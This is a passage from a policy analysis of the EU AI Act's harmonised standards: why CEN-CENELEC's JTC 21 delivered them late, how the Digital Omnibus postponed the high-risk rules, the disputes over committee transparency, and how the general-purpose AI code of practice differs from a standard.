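Most of the standards are hard to use alone. Risk management comes first because it identifies what could go wrong and how serious it would be. In the recruitment case, a risk assessment under prEN 18228 should identify unfair rejection of older applicants. The provider would then need the bias standard to measure this risk and the dataset standard to check whether older people were missing from the training data. The logging standard would help the provider trace individual rejections, and the human oversight standard would help a recruiter notice and overrule them. EN 18286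 requires the provider to organise this work and continue it after the sale. An assessor would then use prEN 18285 to check the result.

The standards also share vocabulary, which creates a problem when one is ready before another. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took seven of its definitions, including those of risk, harm and severity, from prEN 18228, which was then only a working draft. If one of these definitions later changes in prEN 18228, the two standards could define a term as basic as risk differently, and the committee would have to amend EN 18286.

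The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 was also unusual in having no "normative references", meaning other documents that a company must apply to comply with it. An informative annex describes how the other harmonised standards fit in, but a company can build its quality management system before they exist. This probably helped EN 18286 finish first. It also overtook an international draft on logging that was being prepared for adoption as a European standard. Smith reported in autumn 2025 that the experts had reached consensus on that draft but that it had not yet gone to a ballot.

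JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to the whole set, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347. It will explain how the standards relate to each other and to the Act, but will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

Even the full set of standards would leave some decisions open. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set meaningful performance limits for every sector, since an error rate acceptable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose a second layer of standards for particular uses. For example, a general standard would define a family of robustness tests, and a clinical one would set the score a diagnostic tool needs on them. Assessors would have to understand both layers, and AI and sector authorities would have to cooperate so that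 neither assumes the other is checking.

The gaps in the set of standards directly affect some manufacturers. For example, following EN 18286 does not help a toy maker avoid an outside assessment of a product with high-risk AI, because avoiding it depends on standards or common specifications for Articles 8 to 15.

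## Why the standards came late

By October 2026, almost eighteen months after the Commission's first deadline, CEN and CENELEC had finished one of the requested standards, and the EU had postponed the rules that the standards support.

### The deadlines

| Set in | Set by | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission, in M/593 | 30 April 2025 | No requested standard ready |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | "2026" | One standard by October 2026 |
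| June 2025 | The Commission, in M/613 | 31 August 2025 | No requested standard ready |
| September 2025 | JTC 21's secretariat | First standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 | EN 18286 adopted in July 2026 |
| October 2025 | The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC | Key standards by the fourth quarter of 2026 | One standard by 21 October 2026, the rest in development |

The "2026" date comes from Kroet's April 2025 Euronews report, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. At that point, the August 2025 deadline was only a proposal in the Commission's January 2025 draft. The Commission therefore signed the deadline into M/613 two months after CEN and CENELEC had said publicly that they would miss it.

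When the Commission signed, none of the requested drafts had reached public enquiry. Even if an enquiry had opened that day, it would have run until mid-September if it took as long as the later one on EN 18286, so nobody could have met the new date by the normal procedure.

The second deadline also seems to have caused some confusion. In September 2025 JTC 21's secretariat prepared a presentation for government officials, which the Council of the EU circulated. One slide puts the deadline in August 2026, a year later than M/613 does. This may be a mistake, or the secretariat may have been working towards the month when the high-risk rules were then due to start.

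ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (November 2025) gives the most detailed account of the individual drafts. The latest account, the European Parliament's briefing of 21 October 2026, describes all the unfinished standards simply as under development, which could mean anything from a first working text to a draft that has already passed its enquiry.

| Standard | Stage in November 2025 | Status in October 2026 |
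|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | At public enquiry | Published and cited |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | With the Commission for a preview before enquiry | In development |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Working group handling requests to reconsider parts of the text | In development |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Committee draft expected that month | In development |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Working draft expected in December | In development |
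| Bias (prEN 18283) | Working draft expected in December | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229) | Being written to a new scope | In development |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | No stage given | In development |

The standards on datasets and bias were still far from finished two and a half years after the first request. They were working drafts, which are early texts that circulate inside the working group.

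JTC 21 was also still deciding what each document should cover. In autumn 2025 it approved new scopes for a two-part trustworthiness standard, the second part covering accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's list of major projects showed the standard in three parts, none of them on accuracy or robustness.

### What slowed the work

Most explanations of the delay come from people with a stake in the work. The standards bodies stress the complexity of the task and the need for consensus, while the Commission has pointed to faults in the drafts. The dates and documents support some of these explanations better than others.

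The early request explains much of the first delay. CEN and CENELEC had 23 months between M/593 and the April 2025 deadline, but the Act was not in force for about 14 of those months, so they had to work from a proposal that legislators were still changing. EN 18286 later took about eight and a half months from the start of enquiry to adoption. At that pace, a standard due on 30 April 2025 would have had to be ready for enquiry by mid-August 2024, about two weeks after the Act entered into force.

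The early request explains less of the later delay. In M/613 the European Commission updated the detailed requirements to match the final Act but wrote that the scope and technical content of the standards should stay the same. JTC 21 therefore did not have to start again. Even so, EN 18286, the fastest of the set, was adopted almost two years after the Act entered into force.

The number of linked standards probably slowed the committee down. The cybersecurity group held talks with the other working groups to align its draft with theirs. The first standard to be finished, EN 18286, does not depend on the others. This also fits the explanation, though a single case is weak evidence.

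Some sources wrongly put the number of standards for the Act as high as 40, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. JTC 21 does have many other projects, though. In September 2025 the technical board that oversees the work of CEN and CENELEC stopped the registration of new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The board accepted that some of the new proposals met a market need, so it probably held them back because they needed the same experts as the requested standards.

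The standards bodies prefer to explain the delay by the need for consensus in such a large committee. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* counted more than 300 experts from 24 countries at JTC 21's meeting in May 2025, and over 1,000 more in the national committees that follow its work. The secretariat told government officials that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and runs a website that tracks the drafts, described heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance.

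This explanation is plausible, but it also suits the standards bodies, because it presents the delay as a result of including everyone. The number of participants alone cannot explain why drafts progressed at different rates. The working group on quality management agreed unanimously on the text of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, but was still handling requests to reconsider its risk management standard that November. Standards bodies are familiar with quality management but not with risk to fundamental rights, so the subject probably mattered at least as much as the number of participants.

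There is less evidence on whether a shortage of labour delayed the standards. Standards bodies do not normally pay the experts who write the drafts, so these experts depend on their employers or give their own time. Smith listed the standards organisations' limited resources among the causes of delay, and the secretariat said it had allocated more resources, but neither gave staff numbers or hours. The board's pause on new projects suggests a shortage of expert time, but it could also mean that the committee had enough people and had taken on too much work.

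Smith also argued that the Commission had asked for standards in areas where no state of the art existed and where international standards offered no model. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management duty supports part of this. But international standards may not have been faster. ISO registered a draft on logging in September 2025 and planned to open a three-month ballot on it that November, but the standard was still unfinished in July 2026. The international standard on evaluating systems that process language was also unfinished at that point.

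Relations between the European and international committees were also poor at times. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*, which is critical of the EU's approach, describes a pause in their cooperation. According to the article, many experts felt that Europeans already had two chances to shape a text because their national bodies vote in both committees. The article does not show how much the pause delayed the standards.

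The faults that the Commission found in its February 2025 review cannot have caused the first delay, because CEN and CENELEC had already reported significant delays in September 2024. They may well have contributed to later delays, since a working group has to renegotiate a passage when it learns of a fault in it. The Commission also has an interest in this explanation, because if the drafts were poor, less of the blame falls on the request it issued before the law was final.

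Late standards are common elsewhere in EU product law, as Smith pointed out. The revision of the cement standard EN 197-1 went on for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. These cases suggest that the Commission's deadlines would have been optimistic even for a less novel subject.

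### The shortcuts of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. As one of these measures, they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". The six included work on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note to clients.

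The other measure let drafts skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. About 24 weeks passed between the end of the enquiry on EN 18286 and its adoption, and skipping the vote could avoid much of that time.

CEN-CENELEC explained that, under the shortcut, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. If a consumer group noticed during the enquiry that the bias standard did not require the provider of a recruitment tool to test for discrimination against older applicants, the committee could normally close the gap before publication. Under the shortcut, the first edition would still have the gap, and the Commission would have to decide whether to cite it, restrict the citation or wait for the second edition.

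Within a week, leaders of several standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They objected to handing the final drafting to selected experts because they believed it violated the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS reported that critics within CEN-CENELEC also expected the shorter process to seriously harm standardisation.

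CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted "institutional partners" and the organisations that represent groups such as consumers, workers and small companies. They stressed that the working groups would still see each draft and that every national member and stakeholder could still take part in the enquiry. JTC 21's chair then prepared a plan for carrying out the measures. According to ETUC, the plan took the experts' concerns into account, but ETUC's newsletter is not an independent source because a JTC 21 task group reviews it.

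The reply addresses openness better than consensus. An expert who can comment on a nearly finished text has less influence than one who can hold up a clause until the others address the problem, and a comment at the enquiry may have no effect until the second edition. National bodies could still vote down a bad draft, but that would mean rejecting the whole text to correct a single clause. However, the project leaders were defending their own role as well as a principle, and the ordinary process had already missed two deadlines.

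No published standard yet offers a way to judge the dispute. The working group had agreed on EN 18286 by the day the boards' meeting began, so that standard did not need the drafting group, and it later went through a formal vote after all. A year after the boards' decision, none of the other requested standards had been published.

### How the delay changed the Act

JTC 21 held its next plenary meeting in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission used the meeting to stress the urgency of the overdue standards. On 19 November, during the meeting, the Commission published its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

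The proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, such as common specifications or guidelines. The rules would have applied to the uses in Annex III six months after the Commission confirmed that the support was adequate, and to products twelve months after. If the Commission never confirmed it, the rules would still have applied to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028.

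This would have spared companies from complying before there were standards to follow. But companies could not have known the starting date in advance, and slow work in a private committee could have delayed the law. Some of the companies that send experts to that committee would have benefited from the delay.

Parliament and the national governments removed the condition and made the two latest dates fixed. The date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

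The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted version of the Omnibus, lists late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and product-assessment arrangements as problems alongside the late standards. Even if CEN and CENELEC had delivered the standards on time, some countries would have had no authority ready to enforce the rules.

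Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's briefing says that Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 29 May 2026. That date is probably a mistake, because the Official Journal gives 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision, and other reports support the later dates. A Parliament press release records the June vote (423 in favour, 57 against, 174 abstentions), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on the day it happened.

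The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started to apply. The legislators had shortened the usual waiting period to three days because the matter was urgent. Until that summer, a provider of recruitment software had to prepare for duties starting in August because it could not be certain that the EU would postpone them in time.

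The postponement also lets more systems stay outside the rules after they start. Under the Act's grace period, if a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that first sold its recruitment tool to a private employer in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version in 2028. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale.

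The amended Act depends more heavily on standards than the original did. The Commission now has to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another product law. These new standards should build on the harmonised standards already cited under each law, so the people writing them need the missing AI standards first.

Machinery moves to a separate regime, and the Commission will write the AI requirements into the machinery law. Until that law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act. The delay at JTC 21 can therefore hold up work in other committees and industries.

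### Why the Commission wrote no common specifications

The standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, which is one of the grounds in Article 41 for common specifications. It was less clear whether the Commission could still expect to cite suitable standards within a reasonable period, because CEN and CENELEC were promising them for the end of 2026 and the Act does not define a reasonable period.

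The Commission's public statements suggest that it preferred to wait. In April 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that it "might consider temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers if delays or gaps made them necessary. He added that standards were not mandatory for developing high-risk systems, although they would make compliance much easier. The Commission's later position was that it would reconsider if a finished standard fell short, so it would decide only after CEN and CENELEC had delivered.

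There are practical arguments for waiting. Officials who wrote common specifications would have faced the same questions as JTC 21, such as how a provider should set an error limit for recruitment software, with far fewer experts to answer them. They would also have had to repeal each specification once they cited a standard on the same subject, so companies might have had to adjust twice. And some experts might have put less effort into the standards if they expected official rules.

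The Commission's choice to wait also contributed to the delay that justified the postponement. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the legislators wrote that the late arrival of standards and "common specifications" had helped make the original date unworkable, and only the Commission can adopt common specifications. They also wrote that the Commission should ensure that support for the high-risk rules is in place in good time, which leaves it less room to blame the standards bodies for another delay.

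### Whether the postponement only bought time

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. The criticism of the Omnibus is largely right on that point, because a later starting date leaves most of those requirements unchanged.

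Time, however, was one of the things the standards lacked. EN 18286 gives a rough measure of whether sixteen months is enough. It took eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard has to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, and companies would then have no time to put it into practice before the rules apply. A draft that skips the formal vote could enter enquiry perhaps five months later. For products, a standard that goes through the formal vote has to enter enquiry by mid-August 2027.

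The Commission will probably also have to extend or replace M/613, which expires before most of these dates.

If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them, because the EU removed the Commission's proposed link between the two. Providers would then have to find their own ways to show that their systems comply, and many manufacturers would have to pay for an outside assessment. In November 2025, CMS advised its clients to work on data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing without waiting for the final texts. The EU could also amend the Act again, but after one postponement companies may be tempted to count on a second and put off the work.

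## Who writes the standards and who can see the work

CEN and CENELEC publish the titles of JTC 21's projects but not the names and employers of the people who write the standards. As a result, campaigners and the Commission cannot agree on whether most of those people represent business.

### How an expert joins

To join JTC 21's working groups, an expert must first join the AI committee of a national standards body, which can then appoint the expert to the European groups. Law professor Ho-Dac, for example, describes herself in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as a volunteer member of the AI committee at AFNOR, the French body. This route somewhat favours large companies, because a firm with offices in five countries can seek a place on five national committees, while a small firm usually has access to one.

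The main burden on experts is time. Someone who worked on the standards one day a week from the Commission's first request in May 2023 to the adoption of EN 18286 in July 2026 would have spent about 150 working days on them. A large software company can make this part of an employee's job, but a charity with four staff would struggle to spare anyone. Orgalim, a federation of European technology manufacturers, also sees a problem and wants tax incentives for companies that take part in standardisation and funding for small companies.

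The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that might otherwise be missing. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission gave their average yearly grants, which cover all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
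| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Some of these roles are influential. A representative of small firms, for example, leads the group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk management standard. The four organisations can argue against a clause while a working group is looking for consensus, but only the national bodies vote on whether a draft passes.

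According to the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system, EU funding covers most of the four organisations' costs. They still struggle with the length of the process and a lack of people who know how standards work. They also believe uneven participation in the national committees weakens them at European level.

Groups outside the four that receive funding also take part. The Commission names 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms for bias.

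### Two counts of the membership

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded that the technology industry dominates the committee. CEN and CENELEC did not disclose the participants, so the group had to identify them and their employers itself. It identified 143 members. Kroet (2025) noted in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that 55% of them came from business, which included consultancies as well as companies. The group also counted 23 academics (16%) and 13 people from civil society (9%).

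The sample is the main weakness of this count. JTC 21 had more than 300 experts a few months later, so the count may cover fewer than half of them, and members who are easy to identify may differ from the rest. For instance, the report quotes an Oracle executive's LinkedIn post about the company's work on AI standards. An official or an academic might have less reason to publicise such work, though some companies may also prefer to stay quiet. The 55% figure also combines the largest technology companies with small firms and consultants, so it does not by itself show that a few large companies dominate.

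The committee's task group on inclusiveness launched its own questionnaire on 14 March 2025. It asked experts in the working groups about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

This method reaches people whom an outsider could not find, but it relies on how they describe themselves. The Commission gave no exact percentage and did not say how many experts answered. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login. Experts who care about inclusiveness may also be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. On the other hand, a trade union representative leads the task group, and a union would have little reason to understate the influence of business.

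The two results may not conflict, because "independent" can cover a self-employed consultant. A committee of 100 people might have 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, public authorities and civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory's method would put 55% on the business side. If the consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, 60% would fall into the four groups that the Commission added together. Both figures would be accurate, and the disagreement would be about whether clients influence what the consultants say in meetings.

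The committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so it cannot settle the question. The Commission says it has no official statistics on the subject.

Neither count measures influence. Each person counts as one member, but an employee who attends every meeting and drafts text between them will probably shape a standard more than a volunteer who attends twice a year. The small drafting group of October 2025 probably also gives more influence to the most active members, because CEN and CENELEC wanted to fill it with experts who were already active.

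The Commission also defends a strong industry presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build these systems, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This is a good reason to include many engineers, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers' names private.

CEN-CENELEC said in October 2025 that JTC 21 had attracted "the widest participation of stakeholders ever engaged in European AI standardization". The comparison means little because JTC 21 is the main European committee on the subject. An article in The European Files argues that the inclusive process ensures balanced results. An open process makes balanced results possible but cannot ensure them when some participants have far more time than others.

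### What outsiders can see

Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the bodies taking part in the work. Under a code of conduct that the chair presents at the start of each meeting, participants should also not reveal who said something, or whom that person represents, without consent. These rules can help people speak frankly and change their minds, but they also prevent outsiders from learning, for example, that a recruitment software company argued for a weaker test of such software.

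The public can see the work programme, the committee's website and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. Anyone can also comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the working group has settled most of the difficult choices, and the draft does not show which alternatives the group rejected or why.

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Yet its officials attend the meetings, and several can log in to the committee's folders. EU law on access to documents covers only what an institution holds, so public access depends largely on whether the Commission "holds"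 a file that its officials can open on someone else's platform.

The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider, which is the step before a court case, but it did not. It had already complained to the European Ombudsman in July.

### How far the court rulings reach

The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. One reason was that the Commission controls the process, including through "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

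*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned a request by two non-profits to the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. EU institutions must refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Standards bodies have a commercial interest because they earn money by selling standards. The Court found an overriding public interest because the standards formed part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

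Corporate Europe Observatory extends this reasoning from the finished text to the process. It argues that if standards are law, the principles of openness and transparency should also apply to how they come about. The Commission plays a central role in that process, so in the group's view it has a duty to enforce those principles. The group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including:

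- publication of the experts' affiliations
- a public declaration of interests and clients by consultants
- public minutes and working documents
- a better balance of interests on the committee

The Commission replied that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, because a standard has no legal effect, and so is not part of EU law, until it is cited. It says the ruling does not apply to minutes, agendas or experts' contributions either. It adds that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

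This is a reasonable reading of the 2024 judgment, which concerned finished standards. But it does not settle the wider question, because the test of overriding public interest applies to any document that an institution withholds on commercial grounds, whether or not the document is law. The public may have a different interest in the drafting papers, which is to learn who is shaping a future rule while there is still time to object. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

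The Commission publishes proposed EU laws, although they have no legal effect either. The closest equivalent in standardisation is the enquiry draft, which is already open to comment. The complaint is therefore strongest about what the enquiry leaves out, mainly the drafters' names and interests and the reasons for their choices.

The Commission objected that expert-group rules, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This answers only part of the complaint, because publishing experts' affiliations would exclude nobody. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

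By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Commission cited it in October 2026, and the Commission now has to disclose it on request. The minutes of the group that wrote it would still be confidential.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how they work. The European Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's statement and found it difficult to reconcile with the Court's language about detailed monitoring.

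In its February 2026 reply, the Commission called the quotation incomplete because it had also mentioned its power to review finished standards. It now accepted responsibility for monitoring the process in detail and checking the final texts. It listed improvements it had made since the 2016 judgment, but the only standardisation handbook it cited dates from 2015. Its closer involvement in JTC 21, including the February 2025 review, is better evidence of improvement.

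After further questions about what the Commission could require of the standards bodies, Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation.

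The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), took its headline from this part of the decision. The Ombudsman cannot force an institution to act, and only a court could decide whether the public has a right to the minutes. Her finding on the review of standards was also based on a short record, because the Commission had cited only one standard for the Act by then.

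The EU may change the rules by legislation instead. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, lists new transparency and inclusiveness requirements in the proposal. At the *Expert hearing* held by the EESC, an EU advisory committee, a Commission official said that one aim of the reform was to carry out the Court's rulings, and that the Court wanted standards to be public, free and accessible. That concerns access to finished standards, which is easier to grant than access to the drafting.

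### Whether standards bodies should deal with fundamental rights

The committee's makeup matters more when its standards affect fundamental rights than when they only set technical details such as the diameter of a test rod. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) points out that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to implement rules on fundamental rights. Ho-Dac likewise calls the Act's references to these rights unprecedented in EU product law of this kind. The Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that they might appear to be "a new challenge".

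The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, for which Shrishak wrote, was among the groups warning that standards bodies may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to protect fundamental rights. A product engineer can be excellent at testing software but know little about discrimination law. Better training would still leave an objection of principle, because fundamental rights often have to be weighed against other interests, and in a democracy people expect legislators and courts to do that.

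Ho-Dac replied to this in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. She argued that the main dangers of some AI systems are violations of rights, so a risk management standard that left out rights would miss the risks it was supposed to reduce. She did not see such standards as a retreat by the legislator, because their purpose is to support the law and they can help engineers understand what it requires. She also accepted that some criticisms of the standardisation process were valid and needed an answer.

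Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants under 50 and 9% of those over 50. A bias standard can specify how to measure this gap, how many test cases the provider needs and what it must record. Engineers and statisticians are well placed to write such rules, and Ho-Dac's argument is convincing for this part of the work. Their technical expertise does not settle whether a three-percentage-point gap is acceptable. If the committee set the limit at five points and the Commission cited the standard, authorities would have to presume that the tool met the Act's requirement on bias. A rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law, but would first have to find out about the gap.

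The committee could avoid that choice by setting no limit. The provider would then choose one, and a company has even less claim than a standards committee to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. To keep the decision under public control, legislators or the Commission would have to set the limit or review the provider's choice closely.

ANEC takes a similar view, although it sits on the committee. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* summarises ANEC's demand that standards remain a technical tool and follow political decisions. ANEC wants the Commission to give clearer instructions in its requests and to keep final responsibility for compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also wants a permanent Commission team of experts from several disciplines to assess the standards. The Commission already uses its own staff for the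 AI Act, but its reply to the Ombudsman mentions their expertise in AI and standardisation but not in fundamental rights.

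## Why general-purpose models got a code of practice and how it was drafted

The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts to write a code of practice for the duties on general-purpose models, instead of using JTC 21. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, less than a year after the AI Act entered into force. Negotiators had added codes to the Act late in the talks, as part of a compromise with governments that wanted codes instead of binding rules.

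### How codes entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed few duties on companies that make AI models. A company that supplied a pre-trained model for a high-risk system was expected only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the system's provider. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 political deal, explains that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers.

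The national governments changed course several times. Slovenia excluded general-purpose AI from the Act when it held the Council presidency, and France later added a separate title for it. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That position extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details to later rules from the Commission. A provider could avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

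The European Parliament was slower and had more time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it proposed writing duties for "foundation models", then the common name for general-purpose models, into the law itself. Providers would have had to look for and reduce foreseeable harm, including harm to people's health and rights, the environment and democracy.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed rules for foundation models. In a joint paper seen by Reuters, they instead backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

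Spain, which then held the Council presidency, sought a compromise. Its text of 28 November 2023, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contained an early version of what is now Article 56, called "Article E". Spain described the duties as "very limited" and would have let providers demonstrate compliance by following a code that the Commission had approved. The text would have required providers of models with systemic risk to help the Commission get the codes written, whereas the final Act only provides for inviting them to help.

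The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on models in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December 2023. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the codes would complement the rules instead of replacing them. France, Germany and Italy therefore got codes, but only as a way to meet duties the law imposed.

The deal also made the codes temporary. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act*, the agreement let providers of systemic-risk models rely on codes until harmonised standards were published. Spain's text required a provider that did not follow an approved code to show other adequate means of compliance, but neither clause on this point mentioned harmonised standards.

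The timetable left little choice but to start with a code. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, whereas the first high-risk standard took almost three and a half years from request to citation. Even if the Commission had requested standards for models on the Act's first day, companies would probably have had to start complying without them. Article 56 therefore required the codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, which left three months to assess them before the duties began.

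### How a code differs from a standard

Codes of practice differ from harmonised standards in almost every respect, although the European Commission calls the two "similar" in its FAQ on standards because both are practical tools for complying with the Act.

| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint to a CEN and CENELEC committee | Thirteen experts whom the AI Office appointed, after comments from companies, academics and others |
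| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption of conformity |
| Approval | National bodies vote, then the Commission assesses the text | The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether it is adequate |
| Revision | The committee prepares a new text, which goes through the procedure again | The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, and signatories choose whether to sign an update |
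| Deadline | The Commission sets it in the request | The Act set it at 2 May 2025 |
| Access to the text | National bodies sell it, but the Commission must disclose a cited standard on request | Anyone can download it free of charge |
| How a company adopts it | It applies the standard, without signing anything | It signs the code, can leave out a chapter and can withdraw at any time |

The difference in legal effect matters most when the AI Office doubts a company's work. Suppose the Office suspects that a company's tests would have missed a model's ability to help plan a cyberattack. If the company had followed a cited standard covering such tests, the Office would have to show that the tests fell short of the Act. If the company had followed the code instead, it could point to the code, but it would still have to convince the Office if the doubts remained.

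The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) both warned that following the code would not be "conclusive evidence of compliance", which is also true of following a cited standard.

In practice, the gap between the code and a harmonised standard may be smaller than the law suggests. The AI Office supervises the companies and helped find the code adequate, so it would be awkward for the Office to fault a company that had carried out every measure in full. A court would not be under that pressure, so a company that expects a legal dispute has more reason to want a standard than one that mainly expects to deal with the Office.

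The rules on revision also affect how strict the code can become. The AI Office can propose changes without a ballot of national bodies, which should make updates faster. But the European Commission says in a separate FAQ on signing the code that it will invite signatories to sign each updated version. Companies can therefore decline to sign a version that requires stricter tests. They would still have to comply with the Act, but the Office could not simply hold them to the new text.

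### The decision not to request standards yet

The first draft, from November 2024, described the code as a "bridge" until the adoption of harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The third draft, from March 2025, said only that the code "may serve" as one. That same month, the Commission's annual work programme still included standards on the duties for general-purpose models.

External bodies were developing technical standards for high-risk systems, but the Commission had asked nobody to write standards for general-purpose models. Some observers assumed that this work had begun too. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), for example, said that September that the code should make compliance easier while external bodies develop the technical standards.

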